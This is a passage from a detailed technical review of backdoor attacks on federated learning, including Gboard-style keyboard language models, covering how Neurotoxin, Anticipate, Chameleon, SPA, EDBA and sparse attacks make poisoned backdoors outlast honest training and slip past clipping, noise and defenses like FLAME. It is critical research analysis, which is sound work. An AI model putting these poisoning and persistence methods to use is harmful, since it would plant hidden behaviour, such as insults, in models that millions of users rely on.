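RING matters less for a system like Gboard. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if only the server adds noise, attackers have no client noise to imitate. Under secure aggregation, the server also can't inspect individual updates, so attackers don't need to disguise theirs. The results are a good reason not to trust noise that clients add themselves, but they don't cover the client-level, server-side noise that Google uses for its keyboard.

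### Clipping and noise in Google's keyboard

Google has published its settings in some detail. It launched its first keyboard model with a formal guarantee, for Spanish, in February 2022, and *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) states that all new training of Gboard language models requires differential privacy. The stated aim is for models to learn patterns that many users type and nothing unique to one person, which is close to a description of a model that ignores rare-input backdoors. (Apple has also used federated learning, for Siri and its QuickType keyboard.)

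Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, give these settings for the next-word models:

- **Clients per round:** at least 6,500, from populations of roughly 0.8 to 16.6 million devices.
- **Norm bound:** 5 for British English, with similar values for other languages.
- **Noise:** a standard deviation of 7 times the norm bound, added to the sum of the updates.
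- **Length of training:** 530 to 3,600 rounds, with each device in at most two to eight of them.

A year later, *Efficient Language Model Architectures for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024) reported live tests on English keyboards with the same number of clients and norm bound, over 3,000 rounds.

With these numbers, one client can move the model by at most 5/6,500, or about 0.0008, per round, compared with 0.1 in the toy model. (Google's server also uses momentum, which carries part of each update over into later rounds and eventually multiplies its effect about tenfold.) But bigger rounds also contain more attackers. If an attacker controls a share M of all clients, an average round includes M · n of them, and together they can move the model by

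M · n · B/n = M · B

Large rounds protect against a lone attacker. But if an attacker controls a fixed share of the population, the number of clients per round cancels out, so larger rounds give no extra protection through clipping alone.

Large rounds let Google add a lot of noise without ruining the model. In any one direction, the noise's standard deviation is seven times the largest contribution a single client can make, so a backdoor that a few clients push for in one round would disappear in the noise.

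Noise gives less protection against an attacker who persists over many rounds. Suppose one hostile client among the 6,500 in each round (about 0.015%) always pushes the model in the same direction, honest clients do not counteract it, and each round's noise is independent. After 49 rounds, the pushes add up to 49 contributions, and the noise has a standard deviation of 7 × √49 = 49, so the two are equal. After 400 rounds, the pushes add up to 400, but the noise has a standard deviation of only 140. Google's training algorithm, DP-FTRL, correlates the noise across rounds so that it builds up even more slowly, which preserves accuracy but also helps the attacker.

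The formal guarantee doesn't rule out such an attack. For the models that re-rank suggested words, Xu and colleagues report values of ε between 5.1 and 9.6. In the worst case, these values allow a single client to make an outcome about 170 to 14,000 times as likely. The real influence of one phone is surely far smaller, but the guarantee can't show that, and it is even weaker for hundreds of phones.

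The limit on participation may be a bigger obstacle. In Lycklama and colleagues' tests, one client attacked in every round. On Gboard, a timer keeps a phone out of training for two to six days after it takes part, so an attacker would need many phones taking turns to attack that often. The timer should still limit attackers who only poison data, since their phones still run Google's own software. A hijacked phone might ignore the timer and also skip the clipping, which Xu and colleagues' algorithm performs on the device. Their privacy guarantee explicitly covers only well-behaved clients.

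The keyboard also limits which rare inputs an attacker can use. Its next-word models have vocabularies of only about 10,000 to 20,000 words, so they would probably process a name like Lanthimos the same way as any other unknown word. An attacker would have to build a rare phrase from common words, and honest users who type parts of that phrase might then correct the backdoor even if they never type the whole phrase.

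Google's newer system, which trains on uploaded data inside protected server hardware, removes some of these weaknesses. According to Daly and colleagues, devices upload their data once, before training begins, and the server schedules them to take part equally often, with each device's turns spaced as far apart as possible. Attackers can therefore no longer adapt their data to the current model or take part more often than others. Google also reports better accuracy with smaller privacy budgets than before.

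The remaining threat is poisoned text sent from many phones at once, containing a phrase that honest users rarely type. Lycklama and colleagues tested rare targets without noise. Naseri and colleagues tested server-side noise, but with at most about 100 clients per round. Li and colleagues tested a rare-input backdoor under noise that clients added themselves. None tested a rare-input backdoor against server-side noise in rounds of thousands of clients.

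## Why backdoors fade, and the Neurotoxin attack

A backdoor that gets past a norm bound must also survive the training that continues after the attacker leaves, because users encounter it only if it is still in the model when the operator releases it. The backdoor that Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted in a single round immediately began to weaken. Zhang and colleagues designed Neurotoxin to slow this decay. On Reddit text, it kept a backdoor working for 67 rounds after the attacker left, compared with 11 rounds for the same attack without Neurotoxin. Several features of their experiments probably make these lifespans longer than they would be in production.

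### Durability and lifespan

A backdoor's *durability* is its ability to survive honest training once the attacker has stopped. Zhang and colleagues measure it by the *lifespan*:

l = max { t : α(θₜ, D̂) > κ }

Here t counts rounds, starting from the first one without the attacker. θₜ is the global model in round t, D̂ is the attacker's set of poisoned examples, α is the backdoor accuracy on that set, and κ is a threshold, usually 50%. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Lachnit and Karame, 2025) defines lifespan the same way.

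Zhang and colleagues' verbal definition of the lifespan differs slightly from the formula. It is the first round in which accuracy drops below the threshold. The two definitions nearly agree if accuracy falls smoothly. But if the threshold is 50% and accuracy dips to 48% in round 12, recovers, and then stays below 50% after round 30, the lifespan is 12 by the verbal definition and 30 by the formula.

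A backdoor's measured lifespan also depends on the threshold. In the Reddit example, the plain attack's backdoor accuracy fell below 50% after 11 rounds and reached zero after 24. Neurotoxin's fell below 50% after 67 rounds but was still above zero after 170, so some users could still have seen the planted output long after the backdoor's measured lifespan ended. *STAIN-FL* (2026), a study of backdoors in surveillance systems, uses a 25% threshold and reports that persistence depends on the threshold. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) instead gives backdoor accuracy at 0, 40, 80 and 120 rounds after the attack, which shows more of the decline.

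High backdoor accuracy at the end of an attack doesn't imply a long lifespan. In the Reddit experiments, the plain attack reached 100% accuracy within 40 rounds, but extending it from 40 to 100 rounds still increased the backdoor's lifespan from 11 rounds to 55. In Lachnit and Karame's image experiments, the honest clients' batch size (how many examples they use per training step) and weight decay (a steady shrinking of all weights) had a statistically significant effect on lifespan but not on backdoor accuracy during the attack. However, the settings they examined explained less than a fifth of the variation in either.

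A durable backdoor could still be detected if it lowers ordinary accuracy. In the *STAIN-FL* experiments with plain averaging, continuous attacks lowered ordinary accuracy by an average of 7.5%, above the study's 5% threshold for detectability. Sparse attacks lowered it by 1.7%.

A backdoor can also persist because the attacker keeps taking part in training. Lycklama and colleagues put an attacker in every round, so it could repair whatever honest clients had undone. Their results show that a backdoor can get past a norm bound, but not how long it would last once the attacker stopped.

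### Why honest training erases a backdoor

Zhang and colleagues explain the decay with an example in which the attacker needs to change only one weight, wᵢ. The attacker gets the server to adopt a certain positive value for wᵢ, and from the next round on, only honest clients train. If the best model for their data also uses wᵢ, they may push it back down. Any one of their updates might erase the backdoor, so the chance that it has survived falls with every round. If their best model doesn't use wᵢ, the planted value can stay.

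Honest clients erase the backdoor as a side effect of fitting their own data, even if they don't know it exists. *Chameleon* (2023) describes this as *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of neural networks to lose the ability to do an earlier task once training no longer includes examples of it.

A real backdoor involves many weights, so it usually fades instead of vanishing at once. The toy model of norm bounds also describes this fading. If the attacker leaves at a distance x₀ and honest clients undo a fraction c per round, the distance after t rounds is

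x = x₀ · (1 − c)^t

If the backdoor needs a distance of at least 2 to work and the attacker left it at 4, the backdoor lasts 11 rounds when c is 6% and 68 rounds when c is 1%. These numbers nearly match the Reddit lifespans, though real decay is less regular.

An attacker can therefore make a backdoor last longer by planting it more deeply or by reducing c. Deeper planting is one reason longer attacks leave longer-lasting backdoors, but with c at 6%, doubling the starting distance to 8 adds only 11 rounds. Reducing c helps much more, and both rare inputs and Neurotoxin reduce it.

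*Chameleon* states that forgetting will eventually erase any backdoor, however strong the attacker. That may be true, but training can end before it happens. In one of Zhang and colleagues' digit experiments, a backdoor stayed above the threshold for thousands of rounds.

### Rare inputs and rarely updated weights

Wang and colleagues' rare inputs slow the decay because few honest clients can correct the planted answer. This fits earlier results from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, whose backdoor on cars in front of striped walls worked better than their backdoor on green cars. They thought green cars were closer to the honest clients' data. They also suggested that common trigger sentences get overwritten sooner.

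A backdoor triggered by rare inputs affects few users. Neurotoxin lets the attacker keep a common input by putting the backdoor in weights that honest clients hardly change. An attacker can also combine Neurotoxin with rare inputs, and Zhang and colleagues tested this with images of Southwest planes and Swedish 7s.

An earlier theory helps explain why both methods can work. *FL-WBC* (2021) traced the lasting effect of an attack to the *kernels* of honest clients' Hessian matrices. The Hessian of a client's loss describes how the gradient changes when the weights move, and the kernel consists of the directions in which the gradient doesn't change. If an attacker moves the model in such a direction, an honest client trains as it would have otherwise and doesn't undo the move. More than 60% of the entries in the Hessians were zero in most training steps, which suggests that there are many such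 directions. As a defense, *FL-WBC* proposed that honest clients add small disturbances in these directions while they train.

An attacker can't compute the Hessian of the loss on other clients' private data, but can reasonably guess that honest clients will make only small changes to weights that barely moved in the last round. *PerDoor* (2022), from about the same time as Neurotoxin, similarly places the backdoor in parameters that vary little from round to round. These parameters continued to vary less than the others after the attack.

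The guess is less reliable when honest clients have the trigger in their own data. Before the attack, a weight may stay still because no client's training needs to change it. Once the weight carries a backdoor, the model makes an error on a client's correctly labelled example of the trigger, and training on that example may change the weight. Neurotoxin doesn't remove this source of correction. Zhang and colleagues chose triggers made of common words, but they don't report how often honest users wrote the whole phrases.

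### How Neurotoxin works

Neurotoxin adds one step to an ordinary backdoor attack. The attacker looks at the last global update, the change between two successive versions of the global model, and finds the k% of weights that changed most in either direction. The compromised client then trains on poisoned data as usual, but sets the gradient for those weights to zero at every training step, so only the other weights can change to encode the backdoor.

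Neurotoxin works because a few percent of the weights account for most of the length of an honest update, and the weights that changed most in one round are likely to change again in the next. An attacker who leaves those weights alone avoids most of the disturbance from later honest updates. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent the attack, because every client still receives the new global model and can compare it with the last one to see which weights changed.

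Zhang and colleagues write that the attacker restricts training to the "bottom-k%" of coordinates, but their Algorithm 1 excludes the top k%. With k = 5, the attacker could train 95% of the weights under the algorithm but only 5% under the written description. The results fit the algorithm. Backdoors lasted longest when k was small, and with k at 45% all three Reddit backdoors lasted 16 rounds or fewer, compared with 44 to 124 rounds for the plain attack. Excluding that many weights apparently makes the backdoor too hard to learn.

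Suppose a model has four weights, and the backdoor works as long as the attacker's changes to them add up to at least 1. Honest clients use weights 1 and 3 heavily, so each round their training undoes half of any change to those weights, but only 1% of any change to weights 2 and 4.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last global update | 0.90 | 0.02 | −0.70 | 0.01 | |
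| Plain attack | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.20 |
| Plain attack, one honest round later | 0.30 | 0.099 | 0.20 | 0.099 | 0.70 |
| Neurotoxin | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Neurotoxin, one honest round later | 0 | 0.594 | 0 | 0.594 | 1.19 |

The attacker can see from the last global update that it should avoid weights 1 and 3. The plain attack makes most of its changes to those two weights, and its backdoor stops working after one honest round, while Neurotoxin's still works after 18.

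In the example, Neurotoxin also needs a larger change than the plain attack to plant a backdoor of the same strength. Its change has a Euclidean length of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the plain attack, so it uses up more of a norm bound. Zhang and colleagues expect Neurotoxin to take more rounds than the plain attack to plant a backdoor.

### Lifespans on ten tasks

The Neurotoxin paper tested the attack on ten combinations of dataset, model and trigger type. The server picked 10 clients per round, and during the attack one of them was hostile each round. Neurotoxin also outlasted the plain attack in a test with 100 clients per round. Most of the detailed results are for next-word prediction on Reddit with an LSTM, a fairly small type of language model. The attacker wanted the model to predict an insult after phrases about people or roads in certain places, or about people of certain skin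 colors. The table gives each backdoor's lifespan in rounds, first for the plain attack and then for Neurotoxin.

| Trigger | 40 rounds of attack | 60 rounds | 80 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in a place | 11 → 67 | 18 → 110 | 44 → 197 | 55 → 235 |
| People of a skin color | 17 → 70 | 25 → 105 | 78 → 123 | 108 → 173 |
| Roads in a place | 18 → 54 | 63 → 147 | 124 → 235 | 159 → 173 |

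Neurotoxin's backdoors lasted longer in every case, but their relative advantage tended to shrink with longer attacks. For roads, they lasted three times as long as the plain attack's after 40 rounds of attack and only 9% longer after 100. The small gain there makes sense because Zhang and colleagues treat phrases such as "Roads in Athens" as edge cases, and if honest clients rarely correct a backdoor, Neurotoxin has fewer corrections to avoid. The headline comparison of 11 rounds with 67 comes from the shortest attack and the trigger on which Neurotoxin helped most.

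Zhang and colleagues also shortened the trigger about skin color from three words to one. When a user types the name of a color, the keyboard suggests the rest of the insult one word at a time, as the user accepts each suggestion. The plain attack's lifespan fell from 78 rounds to 32, while Neurotoxin's hardly changed, from 123 to 122. They write that earlier attacks cannot insert single-word triggers, but their own baseline inserted one that lasted 32 rounds, so it would be fairer to say that such triggers used to fade quickly.

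Results on the other nine tasks were more mixed. "Common" here means that the attacker targeted ordinary inputs or phrases made of common words.

| Task | Trigger | Plain attack → Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, with the larger GPT-2 model | Common | Little difference |
| Sentiment of tweets (Sentiment140) | Common | 278 → 416 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | Common | Little difference |
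| Photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | Common | 116 → 279 or 405 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rare | About twice as long |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | Common | 943 → 1,723 |
| CIFAR-100 | Rare | Faded too slowly to measure |
| Digits | Rare | Much longer; Neurotoxin lasted thousands of rounds |
| Digits and letters | Rare | Slightly longer |

The paper gives both 279 and 405 for Neurotoxin on CIFAR-10 without explaining the difference. Zhang and colleagues used a higher threshold on the two sentiment tasks because random guessing is right half the time. The threshold is 75% in their text but 60% in their tables.

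Neurotoxin clearly helped on six of the ten tasks, counting Reddit with the LSTM. How long a backdoor lasted often depended more on the task than on the attack. Even the plain attack lasted 943 rounds on CIFAR-100, probably because each honest client had few images of the targeted class and so did little to correct the backdoor. An attacker's choice of target may therefore matter more than whether they use Neurotoxin.

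Zhang and colleagues also found that backdoors faded much more slowly in GPT-2, which has 120 million parameters, than in the LSTM. They infer that backdoors are harder to erase from large models. This is plausible, since Wang and colleagues had found that larger models were easier to backdoor. But the attack on the LSTM began after 2,000 rounds of training and the one on GPT-2 began at round 0, so the difference may not be due to size alone.

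### Clipping, noise and sparsity

In all the experiments, the server clipped updates to the tightest norm bound that didn't slow down honest training, so the lifespans above are for backdoors that got past clipping. Lycklama and colleagues found that a good bound blocks single-round attacks. These results are consistent with that, because the attacker here took part in at least 40 rounds and supplied a tenth of the updates in each. There were no comparable runs without a bound, so the experiments don't show how much clipping shortened the lifespans.

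In one Reddit experiment, the server also added weak noise, which reduced the plain attack's lifespan from 17 rounds to 13 and Neurotoxin's from 70 to 41. Zhang and colleagues convincingly explain why Neurotoxin lost more. Honest updates already disturb the weights that the plain attack uses, so extra noise makes less difference there. Neurotoxin uses weights that honest updates normally change little, so it is affected more when the server adds noise equally to all weights.

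Even with noise, Neurotoxin's backdoor lasted about three times as long as the plain attack's. But the result suggests that heavier noise, like that used for Gboard, would remove more of its advantage. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Neurotoxin may fail when the plain attack can't plant a backdoor at all, for instance because the server adds a lot of noise.

The Neurotoxin paper also tests SparseFed, a defense that Neurotoxin co-author Ashwinee Panda had helped develop. In each round, SparseFed changes only the weights with the largest combined updates. This should be nearly ideal against Neurotoxin, which avoids the weights that honest clients change most. On the Reddit dataset, SparseFed weakened the attack but did not stop it, and Neurotoxin still outlasted the plain attack. A possible reason is that when honest clients change a weight only a little, a persistent attacker can make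 its own contribution large enough for the defense to let it through.

*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) also tested Neurotoxin, comparing it with a new rival attack under FLAME, the defense that filters out unusual updates and adds noise. Hostile clients took part in the first 400 rounds of training on CIFAR-10 and then left. Neurotoxin's backdoor accuracy declined gradually afterwards, while the rival attack's stayed stable for more than 1,000 rounds. The rival attack's developers ran this test and had an interest in making Neurotoxin look weak, but Zhang and colleagues also found a gradual decline.

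### Curvature

Zhang and colleagues offer a second explanation for Neurotoxin's durability, based on the shape of the *backdoor loss*, which measures the model's error on the attacker's examples. If this loss rises steeply when the weights change, a small honest update can break the backdoor, whereas a flatter loss lets the backdoor survive larger changes.

The Hessian of the backdoor loss, H, measures this steepness. (*FL-WBC* uses the Hessians of the honest clients' losses instead.) Near a minimum, moving the weights by δ raises the loss by about

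½ · δᵀHδ

For a move of length r, the rise is at most ½ · λ · r², where λ is the largest eigenvalue of H. For a move in a random direction, the average rise is proportional to the *trace* of H, the sum of its eigenvalues.

On CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue was 899 for the plain attack and 210 for Neurotoxin, and the traces were 2,331 and 668. A move of length 0.05 in the worst direction would therefore raise the plain attack's loss by about 1.1 and Neurotoxin's by about 0.26. On Sentiment140, Neurotoxin lowered the largest eigenvalue from 0.004 to 0.002 and the trace from 0.097 to 0.027. Neurotoxin's backdoor was flatter and lasted longer on both datasets.

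This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, because honest updates don't move the weights in random directions, and Neurotoxin is supposed to rely on that. Curvature also doesn't predict lifespans across tasks. With the plain attack, the largest eigenvalue was more than 200,000 times smaller on Sentiment140 than on CIFAR-10, but the backdoor lasted only 2.4 times as long. The comparison is rough because the models and thresholds differ, but curvature seems useful at most for comparing attacks on the same task.

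### What the lifespans leave out

A lifespan measures only what happens after a successful attack, not how difficult the attack was. Zhang and colleagues made their shortest attack 40 rounds long because the plain attack needed that many to reach 100% backdoor accuracy on all the Reddit triggers. In most experiments, the attacker took part in every round of the attack. If the attacker took part less often, the backdoor might fade between appearances and never become fully established.

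The Neurotoxin experiments included an attacker who took part in every second round, apparently 40 times over 80 rounds. The plain attack's lifespan fell from 17 rounds to 11, and Neurotoxin's fell from 70 to 51. Durability helped here too, because less of the backdoor disappeared between the attacker's rounds. But one in every 20 updates during the attack was still hostile, which is a lot for a system with millions of phones.

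The main results also provide little evidence about stealth. On Reddit, ordinary accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point during the attack. On CIFAR-10 with a common trigger, it fell from 67.5% to 65.2% with the plain attack and to 62.3% with Neurotoxin. Zhang and colleagues describe both attacks' effects on accuracy as equally minor, but an operator watching accuracy every round would probably notice a 5-point drop.

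A more basic objection is that Neurotoxin uses the same dataset for poison training and testing, according to *BackFed*. The Neurotoxin paper's definition of lifespan supports this, since it measures accuracy on D̂, which is also the paper's symbol for the attacker's training data. A model tested on its own training examples can score well by memorising them, even if the backdoor wouldn't work on new inputs.

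This matters less on Reddit, where the attacker wants a particular phrase to have a particular ending, so the backdoor mostly has to memorise that phrase. It is more serious for the common triggers on photographs, where the attacker mislabelled 512 images from one class. If the model memorised those images, backdoor accuracy could be 100% while most other images of that class still got the right label. The reported lifespans would then overstate how long the backdoor works on other images of the class. The plain attack had the same advantage, so Neurotoxin may still be more durable.

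*BackFed* gives no figures for how much this changes the results. The abstract of a later version says that bugs in the official code of several attacks inflate their reported performance, but it doesn't name Neurotoxin. *BackFed* also found that Neurotoxin's durability depends on whether the hostile clients share the same training data.

The honest clients' learning rate may also have lengthened the lifespans, because it sets the size of their training steps, and larger steps erase a backdoor faster. Lachnit and Karame noticed that the code for A3FL, another backdoor attack, sharply lowers this rate just as the attack begins. When they kept the rate constant, A3FL's lifespan fell by up to 79%, though ordinary accuracy also fell by up to 9.7%.

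They list a similar schedule from Neurotoxin's CIFAR-10 code. Honest clients' learning rate peaks at about 0.2 in round 500 and then declines to a minimum of 0.0001, reaching it around round 2,000 according to the formula. The CIFAR-10 attacks started in round 1,800 and lasted 200 or 250 rounds, so by the time the attacker left, honest clients would have been taking steps less than 1/250 as large as when the attack began.

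If the published results used this schedule, the CIFAR-10 backdoors lasted as long as they did partly because the honest clients were changing the model so little. The model was still learning, though. With the common trigger, ordinary accuracy rose from 62–65% when the attacker left to 77–78% by the time the backdoor fell below the threshold. Both attacks ran under the same schedule, so the schedule casts more doubt on the absolute number of rounds than on Neurotoxin's advantage.

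### Lifespans and release dates

When an operator trains a model and then releases it, a backdoor matters only if it still works in the released version. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022), which proposes another durable attack, treats backdoor accuracy at the final stage of training as the attacker's real goal. It also notes that the attacker normally doesn't know how many rounds remain.

Suppose training takes 2,000 rounds, within the range Google has reported for its keyboard models, and the attacker's last round is equally likely to fall anywhere in the run. A backdoor with a lifespan of 11 rounds would have about a 0.6% chance of still being above the threshold at release. The chance rises to about 3% with a lifespan of 67 rounds and about 6% with 122. So on Reddit, Neurotoxin improves the attacker's chance slightly, but it remains low unless the attacker can time the attack. With a lifespan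 of 1,723 rounds, as on CIFAR-100, the chance is 86%, so timing hardly matters.

Some operators might instead keep training and release a new version at regular intervals. If they released one every 100 rounds, a backdoor that lasted 67 rounds would end up in a release about two times in three, and one that lasted 11 rounds about one time in nine. Later training on the server doesn't affect a version already on users' phones, so the backdoor keeps working there until the next version replaces it. More frequent releases make a short-lived backdoor more likely to end up in a released model, but they also shorten the time that users are exposed to it.

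Operators can use the decay by training for extra rounds on trusted devices before each release. About 100 such rounds would probably remove the 67-round backdoor, but not one that lasts a thousand rounds. The operator would also need enough trusted devices, and it is hard to know which ordinary phones to trust.

Durability also matters while the attacker is still building the backdoor, because it determines how much of one malicious update's effect remains when the attacker next takes part. If honest training removes 6% of the remaining effect per round, 54% is left after ten rounds and almost nothing after 100. At 1% per round, 90% is left after ten rounds but only 37% after 100, so an attacker who rarely takes part will find it hard to build up even a durable backdoor.

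## Other durable attacks and tests under common settings

Neurotoxin makes a backdoor last by keeping it out of the weights that honest clients change most. Later attacks use other methods, and several of their backdoors lasted about a thousand rounds after the attacker stopped. These results come from small simulations. Where the papers report the attackers' share of updates, it ranges from 2% to 25%. Most of the longest-lasting backdoors also need a trigger that the attacker adds to each input, so they are weak evidence about backdoors that use rare natural inputs. The *BackFed* benchmark provides better evidence because it tests an edge-case backdoor, which uses such inputs, and it found that a norm bound made almost no difference to that backdoor.

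### Simulating future honest updates

An ordinary attacker sends the update that works best right away, although honest clients will dilute it at once and then keep training. Anticipate, the attack in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, looks for the update that will still work several rounds later. The attacker can't see other clients' data, so they imitate those clients with clean data of their own. They simulate the current round, in which the server averages the hostile update with honest ones, and then a few rounds of purely honest training. This produces a series of predicted global models θ₁, …, θₖ. The attacker adjusts the hostile update to minimise

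Σ [L_backdoor(θᵢ) + L_clean(θᵢ)], summed over i = 1 to k

Here L_backdoor is the model's error on the attacker's examples and L_clean is its error on ordinary ones. If the simulated clients would soon undo an update, that update's total is high, so the attacker ends up avoiding the parts of the model that honest training is likely to overwrite. Neurotoxin also tries to avoid those parts, using a rule of thumb.

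In the main tests, the attacker took part in random rounds, which is more realistic than the consecutive rounds in most Neurotoxin experiments. On CIFAR-10, the server picked ten of 100 clients per round and applied a norm bound. The attacker took part in 100 of the first 500 rounds and so sent 2% of the updates in that period. Training then continued for another 1,500 rounds. In the run the paper plots, backdoor accuracy was still about 60% at the end, compared with 20% for a plain attack. The trigger was an artificial pattern of pixels.

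The paper also gives backdoor accuracy after the attacker's last appearance, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Plain attack | Anticipate |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, spread unevenly among clients | 47.6% | 73.8% |
| Photographs, spread evenly | 59.4% | 80.6% |
| Next word on Reddit ("pasta from Astoria is") | 11.0% | 31.3% |
| Tweets about Yorgos Lanthimos | 26.9% | 29.9% |

Anticipate helped least with the tweets, the only edge-case inputs of the four. This may be because honest clients seldom correct such a backdoor, which leaves the attacker little to anticipate. But neither attack kept the tweet backdoor above 30%, so rarity alone didn't make it last here. The attack came early in training, when honest updates are usually large, which may have weakened the backdoor.

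Neurotoxin needs the last global update, but a client that the server picks only occasionally won't normally have the previous model to compare with the current one. For their comparison, the researchers therefore estimated the important weights from the attacker's own clean data. This version of Neurotoxin was more durable than the plain attack, but it was slow to plant a backdoor and did worse than Anticipate overall.

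Anticipate required a graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory to simulate five rounds with ten clients each, so an attacker would have to hijack a phone and do the computing elsewhere. Krum, Multi-Krum and a median-based defense stopped the attack, though all three need access to individual updates.

### Tying the trigger to the target class

*Chameleon* begins with a test of which honest data erase a backdoor. The attacker replaced the global model with one that labelled cars in front of striped walls as birds. The researchers then removed one class of images at a time from the honest clients' data. The backdoor lasted much longer when they removed ordinary cars and faded sooner when they removed birds. Removing other classes had very little effect.

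The first result is direct evidence for Wang and colleagues' explanation of edge cases, which is that most of the correction comes from honest examples that resemble the targets. The result for birds is more surprising because it means that some honest data help the attacker. Each time a client trains on real birds, it strengthens the features that the model associates with "bird", and this also strengthens the backdoor if the model represents the backdoored cars similarly.

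The Chameleon attack exploits both effects. An image classifier turns a photograph into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, then uses the embedding to pick a class. A hostile client trains the first stage so that cars in front of striped walls have embeddings close to those of birds and far from those of other cars. It then freezes that stage and trains the second one as usual. Later training on ordinary cars disturbs the backdoor less, and training on birds helps maintain it.

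The tests used 100 clients, ten per round, with norm clipping. One attacker took part in every round of the attack, which lasted 230 rounds for the natural triggers on CIFAR-10 and 150 on CIFAR-100. The lifespans, at the usual 50% threshold, were:

| Natural trigger | Chameleon | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Cars in front of striped walls (CIFAR-10) | 1,106 | 283 |
| Cars with racing stripes (CIFAR-10) | 264 | 70 |
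| Bicycles on a black background (CIFAR-100) | 661 | 229 |

The paper attributes the shorter lifespan of the racing-stripe backdoor to the stripes varying more in color and position than striped walls do. A backdoor with an artificial trigger also faded sooner when the trigger's pixels moved from image to image. Natural triggers in general have this disadvantage, since real scenes vary.

The bicycle backdoor lasted 661 rounds under clipping alone, but only 150 when weak noise was added, 102 under FLAME and 72 under Krum. Chameleon's lead over Neurotoxin depended on how the data were split between clients. When the split was moderately more uneven, Chameleon's backdoor lasted 261 rounds and Neurotoxin's lasted 230.

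The older attacks faded much sooner on ResNet34 than on the shallower ResNet18. At a 40% threshold, the plain attack's lifespan on striped walls fell from 215 rounds to 13 and Neurotoxin's from 221 to 7, while Chameleon's fell from 1,120 to 567. These figures suggest that backdoors are not always harder to erase from large models, contrary to what Neurotoxin's developers had inferred from GPT-2.

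*SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also moves the trigger's embedding towards the target class, but lets the attacker design the trigger. The attacker first searches for faint noise that already pushes the current model towards the target class. The hostile client then trains the model to represent images with this noise almost exactly as it represents real images of that class.

SPA was tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and German traffic signs, again with ten of 100 clients per round. In the main comparison, the server picked a single hostile client about ten times within 100 rounds. With no defense, SPA's backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 99.9%, compared with 67% for the plain attack, 64% for Neurotoxin and 49% for Chameleon. Methods that make a backdoor last can evidently make it harder to plant, and an attacker who seldom takes part may never plant it well enough to benefit from them.

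To test SPA's durability, Zhu and colleagues raised the number of hostile clients to three. With no defense, backdoor accuracy stayed above 90% for the remaining 900 rounds after the attack stopped. SPA also lasted well against six defenses. These did not include plain norm clipping, but they did include FLAME, which has a clipping step. A3FL, an earlier attack that also optimises its trigger, lasted about as long as SPA.

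Much of this durability may not come from anything the attacker planted. Zhu and colleagues themselves call the noise a "natural backdoor", a weakness the model already has. In the *BackFed* tests, triggers of this kind worked on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 test images before any poisoning. Honest training doesn't remove such weaknesses, so part of the effect would persist even without poisoning. The attacker must also add the noise to every image when the model is in use, and with that access an ordinary adversarial example would often be enough.

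### Separating the backdoor from the main task

EDBA, the attack in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, chooses its trigger in almost the opposite way. The attacker looks for a trigger that changes the model's output on an image as much as possible. The hostile client then trains the model to produce the attacker's chosen output whenever the trigger is present, and updates the trigger as the model changes. The idea is that when the trigger changes the output this much, honest training on ordinary images will have little effect on the model's response to images that contain it.

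EDBA in effect creates the unusual inputs that edge-case attackers hope to find occurring naturally. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' lower bound, which is more favorable to attacks whose targets are unlike ordinary inputs, and with Lycklama and colleagues' success with added marks.

The simulations had 200 clients, ten of which took part in each round. In one test, a single hostile client took part in every tenth round for 200 rounds, sending 1% of all updates, and backdoor accuracy on unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 data reached 95.7%. The paper doesn't give the share of attackers for its longer durability test, in which EDBA outlasted Neurotoxin. In its other tests of defenses on CIFAR-10, 25% of the clients were hostile.

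The server in the durability test used FLAME, which may have been a weak defense. With 10% of clients hostile, *BackFed* measured a backdoor accuracy of 84% for a simple fixed pattern under FLAME, compared with 58% under plain averaging. FLAME caught only about one in nine of the hostile updates.

EDBA's comparisons with other attacks also look unreliable. With no defense, a plain attack with a fixed pattern reached a backdoor accuracy of only 9.4%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. The same kind of attack works well in other studies, so something probably went wrong with it here. The paper also describes its version of Neurotoxin as changing only the top 5% of weights, but Neurotoxin is supposed to avoid the top weights. If the code matches that description, the comparison is weak evidence of how EDBA compares with the real Neurotoxin.

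### Sparse attacks

The attacks described so far change how a hostile client trains. *STAIN-FL* (August 2026) also examines how often the client attacks, and argues that occasional poisoning leaves a more durable backdoor than constant poisoning. The target model detects crimes and accidents in surveillance video, and the attacker wants it to classify these events as normal when the scene is dark. The hostile client mislabels dark scenes and, as in Neurotoxin, changes only the weights that have moved least.

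The experiment simulated four agencies, all of which took part in every round. One was hostile and held 38% of the training videos. The attack began in round 50 and apparently lasted about 30 of the 1,000 rounds. The server used either plain averaging or FedProx, a variant that discourages client models from moving far from the global model, and neither method includes a norm bound.

Under plain averaging, neither the most durable sparse attack nor the continuous attack with the same settings had settled below 20% backdoor accuracy after 919 rounds. At a threshold of 25%, the sparse attack took 250 rounds to settle and the continuous one took 53. Averaged over all the settings for how many weights the attacker changed, the gap was much smaller, at 120 rounds against 82. Under FedProx the gap reversed, with 119 rounds for the sparse attack and 136 for the continuous one. Sparse attacks lowered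 ordinary accuracy much less than continuous ones, so the case for them is stronger on stealth than on durability.

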